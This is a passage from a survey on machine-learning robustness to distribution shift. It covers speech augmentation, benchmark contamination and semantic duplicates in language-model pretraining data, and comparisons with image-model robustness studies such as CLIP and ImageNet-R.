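A noisy recording is roughly the sum of an echoing voice and background sound, which developers can simulate as

x(t) = (s ∗ h)(t) + g · n(t).

Here s is the clean speech, n is recorded noise and g sets the noise's volume. The impulse response h describes the echo a very short sound, such as a clap, would leave in a particular room. Convolution, written ∗, applies that echo to the whole recording. None of this changes what the speaker said, so the transcript stays correct unless the noise drowns out the words.

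Acoustic augmentation can change the sound of speech without changing the words, but text augmentation has to change the words themselves, which can make the label wrong. That may be why simulated noise barely affected Google's narrow model on clean dictation, while random word edits made T5 much less accurate on its own inference task.

Too much distortion in training can still make a recognizer perform worse. *DASH* (2026) trains a recognizer's encoder to produce similar representations of a clean recording and a distorted copy. Combining masking with noise gave the best overall results. Adding echo to that combination made the results slightly worse, perhaps because it blurred the sounds that distinguish words.

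Recent work therefore tries to choose distortions more carefully. *NOPE-HYPE* (2026) selects a set of simulated environments that covers a wide range of noise and then searches for the best simulator settings.

Speech synthesis can teach a recognizer some of the vocabulary and conversational habits that added noise and echo can't. *VibeVoice-ASR-Streaming Technical Report* (2026) describes about 4,500 hours of artificial meetings, made by generating conversation scripts with technical terms and names, turning them into speech, overlapping the speakers and adding room echo. Each script had separate spoken and written versions, so that the recognizer would hear a number read aloud but learn to write it in digits.

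## Can any test still be out of distribution for a model trained on the web?

Researchers usually call a test out of distribution when it differs from the labelled data used for fine-tuning. But a model's web pretraining data may contain plenty of similar text, or even the test itself, so some of the robustness credited to pretraining could come from prior exposure to that text. Searches of pretraining corpora often find overlap with test sets, but its effect on scores ranges from negligible to large.

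### What the model may already have seen

Suppose a sentiment classifier learns from labelled film reviews and does well on kitchen reviews. What this says about its robustness depends on the pretraining corpus:

- If the corpus contains the test reviews with their star ratings, the model may simply be recalling them. Its score is then a poor guide to other kitchen reviews.
- If the corpus contains other kitchen reviews, the model can probably handle more of them, but it may do worse on a kind of product that nobody has reviewed online.
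- If the corpus covers films and kitchens equally well and only the labels come from films, the score shows that the model can carry a task from one familiar kind of text to another.

Leaked test items can distort effective robustness in either direction. On the trend from the earlier worked example, logit(OOD) = logit(ID) − 0.8, a model with 90% ID accuracy should score 80.2% out of distribution. If 30% of the OOD items had leaked and the model got all of them right, it would score 86.1% and seem to have 5.9 points of effective robustness. Leaks in the ID test make a model seem less robust. A model that would score 80% on fresh ID items and 64.3% out of distribution is on the trend. If 30% of the ID items had leaked and the model got all of them right, its ID score would rise to 86%, and it would seem to be 9 points below the trend.

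### Searching for test items

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, indexed 46 terabytes of text and searched it for items from 24 benchmarks. They counted an item as present if at least 80% of its 50-character stretches occurred somewhere in a corpus. By this measure, DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus, contained 40.1% of a sample of SQuAD passages. The Pile contained only 2.8%, even though it includes a copy of Wikipedia, the source of the passages. Exact matching therefore probably misses many passages because of small edits or formatting differences.

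For SQuAD, the search covered only the passages, and a model trained on a Wikipedia article hasn't necessarily encountered in training the questions that annotators wrote about it. SQuAD is often the in-distribution dataset in robustness studies, so familiarity with its passages could make models look less robust. A test can also become familiar after its release. The Pile contained none of the sampled problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, but a web crawl from early 2025 contained 5.5% of them.

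Finding a test item in a corpus doesn't show that it helped the model. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, estimate the benefit as a model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the items not found in the corpus. If a model scores 80% on 300 leaked questions and 60% on the other 700, its overall score is 66% and the estimated gain is 6 points. Across 13 benchmarks, they found that developers had often underestimated the effect, and that larger models gained more when there was room to improve. But *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) estimates that 52% of Natural Questions was contaminated and that this had virtually no effect on the score.

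Leaked items also seem to matter little in natural language inference. *Lost in Inference* (2024) found virtually no score inflation in models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and few or no matches for HANS in their training data. Leaks therefore probably don't explain the large gains pretraining brought on HANS, although those gains came from BERT and RoBERTa, which were trained on different corpora. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tried to detect whether two families of models had seen its inference datasets. The results were mostly inconclusive but suggested the models hadn't memorised the datasets outright.

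### Near-copies of test items

Comparing a model's scores on leaked test items with its scores on the rest underestimates the gain from leakage if training on the leaked items also raises scores on the others.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, showed that this can happen. They searched all the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model, and 1% of its pretraining data for semantic duplicates, which are worded differently from a test item but would teach a model to solve it. They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the programming-contest problems in CodeForces. The standard filters for removing test items each caught at most 6.5% of the duplicates.

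The researchers then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on the other half and on a related benchmark. MuSR and True Detective require reasoning about stories, while MBPP and HumanEval test programming. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Fine-tuning data | MuSR, other half | True Detective | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 28.3 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
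| Exact copies | 87.3 | 27.7 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 86.2 | 29.3 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar text, no duplicates | 68.6 | 25.1 | 48.8 | 53.1 |

The model scored 85.8% on the half of MuSR whose duplicates it was trained on, about the same as on the other half. The duplicates had raised both scores by about 20 points, but the method that Singh and colleagues use would have found no benefit. Some of the gain may come from distillation, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers used in training.

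The gain on MuSR didn't carry over to True Detective, but the model scored close to chance on that test, which may have been too hard to show an improvement. On programming, the duplicates also improved performance on the related benchmark. In a more realistic experiment, with only four duplicates of each test item per 10,000 training examples, the duplicates still put three models 10 to 11 points ahead on the unseen half of MuSR.

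These benchmarks don't test a change of domain, but the same thing could happen with an OOD dataset. A few hundred similar examples in a developer's fine-tuning data could make the task familiar, and a search for matching text might miss them.

### Does similar text raise scores?

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, studied Pythia models, which learned from the Pile. They first confirmed that the Pile had no long overlaps with their test sets. For a phrase q in a question and a related phrase a in its answer, they then calculated

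P(a | q) = C(q, a) / C(q),

where C(q, a) is the number of documents containing both phrases and C(q) is the number of times q occurs. They compared this with the probability that the model gave to the answer phrase. The correlation was strongest for trivia questions, weaker for exam questions and insignificant for translation. As models got larger, it grew stronger only for trivia. Recalling a fact therefore seems to depend on how often the corpus mentions it, while translation depends less on having seen particular phrases together.

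In *LMD3*, Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024) measured how densely training text surrounds each test question in a space of embedding vectors. Adding paraphrases of exam questions to a model's fine-tuning data raised both the density around those questions and the model's accuracy on them. The effect was much less clear for pretraining. Pythia predicted text slightly better where its nearest neighbours in the Pile were closer, but the relationship reversed when the researchers measured density with a random sample of the corpus.

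The strongest evidence against familiarity as a general explanation comes from *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (Yauney, Reif and Mimno, 2023), which compared test examples with every document in the Pile and C4. Within each task, the examples that models got right were no closer to the pretraining text than the ones they got wrong. Familiar wording also doesn't make a task easy. A model could tell whether a forum post was about bicycles or theoretical computer science, but could only guess whether its author had posted it before or after noon.

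Yauney and colleagues note that all their English tests may be so close to web text that the remaining differences don't matter. When they translated more and more of each forum post into another language, accuracy gradually fell. Similarity to web text may therefore matter a great deal when text is unfamiliar, but explain little of the variation in accuracy among ordinary English benchmarks.

Removing text from the corpus gives more direct evidence than these correlations. In experiments by Longpre and colleagues, coverage of the test domain clearly mattered for biomedical questions but not for academic ones, where text from elsewhere in the corpus seems to have made up for the missing papers.

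### Passages that editors have changed

Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, used Wikipedia's revision histories to find text that differs by degrees from what a model read in pretraining. They took passages from six question-answering datasets and collected edited versions of each. They then tested eight models with public training data, ranging from 1.1 billion to 13 billion parameters:

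1. Ask the model each question without the passage, and drop the question if it answers correctly.
2. Compare the edited passage with the Wikipedia article of the same title in the model's training data, and record the highest similarity.
3. Group the passages into ten bands of similarity and calculate the model's accuracy in each.

Accuracy generally fell as similarity decreased. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, OLMo 2 7B scored 71.1% when similarity was between 0.9 and 1.0, and 12.5% when it was between 0.1 and 0.2. In the study's regressions, accuracy fell by an average of about 6.6 points for each 0.1 drop in similarity. The drop averaged 8.4 points on SQuAD 2.0 but 2.4 on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect.

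A score on these yes/no questions can be as low as 12.5%, much worse than guessing, because the first step removed the 49% of BoolQ questions that OLMo 2 7B answered correctly without the passage. If the model ignored the passage and repeated its original answers, it would get nearly all the remaining questions wrong.

Heavily edited passages could also be harder for reasons unrelated to pretraining. The researchers checked that passages still contained an answer in datasets where answers are spans of the passage, but for BoolQ they describe removing only very short passages. Human accuracy didn't consistently fall as similarity fell in the four datasets where they measured it, which suggests that most edited passages remained answerable. The evidence is still correlational. A stronger test would be to give the same passages to otherwise identical models trained on different snapshots of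 Wikipedia. If familiarity is the cause, each model should do best on the versions closest to its own snapshot.

### Prompts from other users, places and periods

In their study of real user prompts, Seegmiller and Preum kept pretraining fixed and changed only the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned three base models on each of 27 sets of prompts from the WildChat collection, producing 81 models. They grouped users by how early they started using the chat service and how many prompts they sent each day.

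In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the models lost an average of 73% of the time to models with the same base that had trained on the target group's prompts. The loss rate varied widely with the kind of shift. The table averages the results for the three base models. Similarity is the MAUVE score, which compares the two sets of prompts on a scale from 0 to 1. Random samples of all the prompts scored 0.96.

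| What differed | Similarity | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The models lost about twice as often in the comparison between user groups as in the comparison between periods, even though prompts differed less between user groups. The size of the shift therefore doesn't explain the pattern. The comparison between periods was milder partly because the rival model's training data also covered the earlier months.

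The rival models may also have benefited from training on prompts similar to those in the test. People who sent many prompts often reused a template with small changes. Seegmiller and Preum removed repeated prompts, but near-copies could still appear in both a rival model's training data and the test. The answers used for training also came from several OpenAI models, so a model trained on one group's data may have learned a particular answer style as well as how to handle that group's prompts.

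The results show that the choice of fine-tuning data still matters after broad pretraining. The 14-billion-parameter model lost about as often as the smaller ones, though its rival was larger too. The study included no models with little or no pretraining, so it can't show how much worse the losses would have been without broad pretraining.

### Is familiarity a problem?

For many users, it doesn't matter whether a task is out of distribution. A lawyer benefits if a model handles contracts well, whether it has read thousands of them or learned to interpret an unfamiliar kind of document. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that developers may reasonably try to bring every common task into the training distribution, but argue that developers who do this should say so, and that even very good interpolation between known examples may not be equivalent to handling new ones.

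The difference matters most where the training data contains little or no relevant text, as with less common languages, private company documents and events after the data ends. Web corpora also change over time, so a domain that is well covered in one model's training data may be less well covered in another's.

Developers can test for this with documents that have never been online. Spiesberger and colleagues also recommend reporting a related benchmark alongside each main one, since a gain on only one suggests the model has learned that particular test. *OODBench* (2026) estimates how much the training data of vision-language models overlap with images meant to be out of distribution.

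Researchers can be more certain that a test is new to a model if they control the whole training corpus. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this by training a model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, then adding typing errors to the test stories. The original stories should contain almost no typing errors, so the researchers can vary how unfamiliar the text is by changing the share of misspelled words. But a model trained only on these stories has had very little of the broad pretraining whose benefits are in question.

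## Does language follow the pattern found in image recognition?

Researchers often say that image models become robust through varied training data and that engineered methods, including augmentation, add little. Language models broadly fit this pattern, but for partly different reasons. Rewording a text can change its meaning, whereas a photograph is easy to alter without changing what it shows. Language researchers also have very few models trained from scratch to compare with pretrained ones, while image researchers have many.

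### The evidence for varied data

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, including 86 that used augmentation, adversarial training or another method meant to improve robustness. Among 78 ordinary models, ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly, and the robustness methods rarely raised a model's accuracy above that trend. Effective robustness to blur, noise and similar corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, and the correlation for adversarial attacks was close to zero.

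Models trained on much more data were the main exception, but their gains were small and uneven. Three scored 1.1 to 2.1 points above the trend, while another, trained on 300 million images, fell slightly below it. Training on a random subset of ImageNet lowered accuracy without changing effective robustness, so more data of the same kind didn't seem to improve it.

OpenAI's CLIP later brought much larger gains. It learns to match web images with their captions, and it classifies a new image by comparing it with a short description of each class. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNet-V2, while CLIP models lose about 6. CLIP differs from earlier models in several ways, which Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested separately:

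- They recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. A CLIP model trained on these photographs and captions was no more robust than a classifier trained on the same photographs with ordinary labels.
- They pretrained a model on about 15 million YFCC photographs without captions, then fine-tuned it on the 11% whose captions contained the name of an ImageNet class. It had about the same effective robustness as a CLIP model trained on all the photographs and captions.
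- They tried more than a hundred ways of wording the class descriptions. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as mixing in random guesses would.
- They tested other models that learn by matching pairs, but with ImageNet photographs alone. These models had little or no effective robustness.

Only changing the images produced a large gain. The models in the last test learn to match altered copies of the same photograph, so they already use heavy augmentation, but it didn't make up for the narrower set of images. The evidence against dataset size as the cause is weaker. Fang and colleagues relied on earlier experiments with subsets of smaller datasets such as ImageNet, which has 1.3 million images, while CLIP trained on 400 million.

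### What remains after fine-tuning

CLIP can classify images without fine-tuning, but most pretrained models need it. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) studied which properties of the pretraining images still matter after fine-tuning. Their main benchmark was iWildCam, in which models learn to identify animals in photographs from some automatic cameras and are then tested on photographs from others.

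The number of pretraining images mattered most. Pretraining on 5,000 images gave about the same robustness as no pretraining, but 25,000 gave a clear gain, even though the fine-tuning set had about 130,000. For a fixed total, it made no difference whether the images covered more classes or showed more examples of each. Pretraining only on objects gave as much effective robustness as pretraining only on animals. Computer-generated fractals also helped, but less than photographs. Realistic images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, worked as well as photographs at 150,000 images, but slightly less well at a million.

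This need not contradict the finding that variety matters more than quantity, because the experiments compared different things. Fang and colleagues compared whole collections, mostly without fine-tuning on a new task. Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same photographs and mostly varied the diversity within collections that were already broad. They also fine-tuned several CLIP models, which all fell on the same line as models pretrained on ImageNet, so on this test CLIP's much larger collection gave no extra effective robustness after fine-tuning.

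The result may not hold for other tasks. On a set of satellite photographs, pretrained models and models trained from scratch followed the same trend after fine-tuning, so pretraining provided no effective robustness.

### Did CLIP's training data already cover the tests?

Some of CLIP's largest gains are on drawings and paintings, which ImageNet's makers tried to exclude but which are common on the web. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found the ImageNet picture most similar to each test sketch, then removed from the training data every web image that resembled the sketch more closely. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images, and CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would be expected to score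 only about 14% on the sketches, so near-copies couldn't explain most of CLIP's advantage.

But many other drawings remained in the collection. A follow-up paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), challenges the earlier conclusion. The researchers trained a classifier to separate natural images from "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and graphics. They used it to build a set of 57 million natural images, and trained CLIP on that set and on others of the same size. The table gives average accuracy in percent on tests from which they had also removed images of the wrong type.

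| Training images | Tests with natural images | Tests with renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. It lost about the same proportion with 4 million training images as with 57 million, which suggests that more photographs wouldn't solve the problem. On new kinds of photograph, however, the model trained only on natural images had as much effective robustness as the others. Varied photographs therefore seem to make a model more robust to other photographs, but it needs drawings in its training data to handle drawings well.

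Ordinary robustness tests can't show how well such models handle kinds of images that are rare on the web. *LAION-C* (2025) introduces a benchmark to test this and describes the question as underexplored.

### Which image shifts can augmentation repair?

The case against augmentation also depends on the test. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, toys and embroideries. The paper tested several ways to improve robustness, including two kinds of augmentation. AugMix combines simple changes such as shifting an image or reducing its number of colours. DeepAugment passes a photograph through a network built to compress or sharpen images, while randomly disrupting the network's calculations. The resulting image has strange textures and colours, but the object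 is usually still recognisable.

The table gives accuracy in percent on ordinary ImageNet photographs from the same 200 classes and on ImageNet-R.

| Model and training | Photographs (ID) | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1 | 36.1 |
| Pretrained on ten times as much labelled data | 93.0 | 37.2 |
| With AugMix | 92.9 | 41.1 |
| With DeepAugment | 92.5 | 42.2 |
| With both | 92.0 | 46.8 |
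| With adversarial training | 74.9 | 31.4 |
| ResNet-152 (larger) | 93.2 | 41.3 |

The two augmentations together added 10.7 points on ImageNet-R and left accuracy on photographs almost unchanged, a clear gain in effective robustness. Pretraining on more labelled photographs added only 1.1 points. Pretraining a different model on a billion Instagram images raised that model's accuracy from 42.5% to 75.8%, but Instagram contains many artworks, so the model may already have seen images similar to those in the test.

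These results are compatible with those of Taori and colleagues, who report 11.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R for the combined augmentations and as much as 29.1 for some models trained on extra data. The two studies differ mainly in how much they generalize from ImageNet-V2, where augmentation did little.

Augmentation also did little when the new images differed in content. Hendrycks and colleagues trained models to recognise types of business from photographs of North American shopfronts. Accuracy was 72.8% on other North American shopfronts and 43.3% on French ones. AugMix raised the French score only to 44.6%. Distorting the training photographs may teach a model to rely less on texture, but it doesn't add examples of French architecture.

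For *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained 1,330 models to study augmentation and pretraining together. With the usual pretrained model, accuracy at detecting tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital was 70.8% without augmentation, 82.0% with standard image changes and 91.8% with mixup. Accuracy without augmentation varied by about 7 points between runs, far less than mixup's 21-point gain. On iWildCam, F1 was 32.0 without augmentation and never rose above 32.8 with it.

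The difference probably comes from what changes between sites. Hospitals stain their slides differently, which altering or blending images can imitate, whereas a new camera brings unfamiliar scenery. The choice of pretrained model mattered much more on iWildCam, where seven models with the same augmentation scored between 28.4 and 40.9. The lowest-scoring model was among the best on tissue slides, so no pretrained model was best for everything. With a suitable one, ordinary training plus augmentation matched or beat the best earlier results on all five of the study's datasets, although some of that improvement came from using newer pretrained models.

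Specialists can design augmentations for a particular shift, such as pasting animals onto new backgrounds, but someone then has to separate the animals from the scenery. *D-GAP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automates this with unlabelled images from the target domain. It splits an image into coarse and fine patterns, measures which ones the model relies on most, and blends those more strongly with patterns from a target image. It beat other general-purpose methods by an average of 5.3 points on four real-world datasets, with the smallest gain, 2.1 points, on iWildCam. Because it uses target images, it is closer to continued pretraining on target text than to ordinary augmentation.

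### Where language agrees

In-distribution accuracy is strongly linked to out-of-distribution accuracy in both language and image recognition. SQuAD scores predict scores on new question-answering datasets, much as ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy on ImageNet-V2.

General-purpose robustness methods are also weak in both language and image recognition. None of the five methods tested on BOSS helped consistently, and adversarial training left question-answering models on their usual trend. For images, *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that adversarially trained versions of CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most tests of natural variation, which covered classification, picking out objects and answering questions about images.

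Full fine-tuning tends to remove differences between pretrained models. Language models with different pretraining corpora can fall on a common line after fine-tuning, as the CLIP models did on iWildCam. More pretraining data still made fine-tuned models more robust in natural language inference and sentiment analysis but not, on average, in question answering. For images, pretraining similarly made a difference on iWildCam but not on the satellite photographs.

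Both fields also have tests that exaggerate sudden progress. ImageNet-A contains photographs that the model ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that weaker models scored close to chance on it, while models better than ResNet-50 gained at least 8 points on it for each extra point on ImageNet. They compare this with Swag, a test of everyday reasoning in text whose makers filtered out questions that existing models could answer. The best model scored 59% when Swag came out, and two months later BERT scored 86%, slightly above a human expert. Such a jump partly reflects how the researchers chose the questions.

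The effect of architecture is less settled. *CLIMP* (2026) replaces CLIP's usual transformer with Mamba and reports an average accuracy of 35.2% on five variants of ImageNet, 2 points above the best transformer trained on the same data. On one of the five, it also beat a CLIP model trained on 167 times as much data. *CLIMP* presents this as evidence that architecture can outweigh scale, but these are raw accuracies, and a single test is limited evidence for the claim. In language models, replacing Llama with Mamba barely changed the relation between loss on general text and loss on test questions.

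### Where the comparison breaks down

Images allow many more easy changes that preserve the label than text does. A cat with distorted colours, for example, is still a cat. The combined image augmentations lowered ResNet-50's score on photographs by only 0.1 points, but random word edits lowered T5's score on its own inference task by almost 24 points. Gokhale and colleagues also found that augmentation helped more with images of digits than with question answering.

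Much text augmentation now relies on a pretrained language model, so the new examples may carry some of what that model learned in pretraining. DeepAugment also uses trained networks, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that networks with random weights could produce useful distortions too, so the benefit for images doesn't depend on a pretrained generator. SSMBA, which masks words and uses a language model to fill them in, hasn't been tested this way. Random weights wouldn't help it, because an untrained language model would produce nonsense.

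Image researchers can fit the baseline trend to models trained only on ImageNet, but most language baselines are already pretrained. Zero effective robustness therefore usually means that an image model has no advantage over training on ImageNet alone, while for a language model it often means no advantage over other pretrained models.

Augmentation looks worse for text partly because most recent text experiments add it to a pretrained model such as BERT, RoBERTa or something larger, while the ImageNet-R experiments added it to a network that had not been pretrained. The 1,330-model study is a closer match for language because all of its models were pretrained. Augmentation still helped greatly there on tissue slides, so pretraining doesn't always make it redundant. Its benefit depends on whether the altered examples resemble the shifted data.

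*The Many Faces of Robustness* cites the 2020 text benchmark as evidence that language models are already robust to many shifts while vision models remain fragile. The missing baseline also weakens this contrast, because the language models had broad pretraining and many of the vision models had none. BOSS later showed that fine-tuned language models can be fragile too.

Larger versions of BERT didn't have smaller generalization gaps in the 2020 benchmark, but the larger ResNet's gap on ImageNet-R was 4.1 points smaller. Some of this difference comes from measuring the gap in percentage points. On the logit scale, the larger ResNet gained 0.16 on photographs and 0.22 on ImageNet-R, while the combined augmentations added 0.44 on ImageNet-R and nothing on photographs. Much of the larger ResNet's gain on ImageNet-R may therefore be what the trend predicts from its gain on photographs, as Taori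 and colleagues found for architectures in general. Size can also help in language, since larger models relied less on word overlap in HANS.

The trend is not a straight line for some shifts in natural language inference, but the same is true of ImageNet-A and the tissue slides, so language differs only partly from image recognition in this respect.

A classifier can distinguish most drawings from photographs, so researchers could train CLIP with almost no drawings. Text domains overlap more in subject, since ordinary web pages also discuss academic topics, so it is harder to tell whether a language model has generalized to a new domain or learned about it from another source.

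### Speech falls between the two

In speech recognition, developers can add noise or echo to a recording and keep its transcript, just as they can distort a photograph and keep its label in image recognition. The speech model Whisper also resembles CLIP, since both were trained on varied web data and work on new tests without fine-tuning.

Augmentation also has similar limits in speech and image recognition. Training with simulated noise helped Google's speech recognizers with noisy dictation but not with telephone conversations. Training on distorted images helped image classifiers on ImageNet-R but did little on photos of French shopfronts.

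Speech recognition is more like text classification when the words change, because adding noise to recordings can't expose a recognizer to new vocabulary. Developers then have to find or write realistic new language, as they do for text classifiers.
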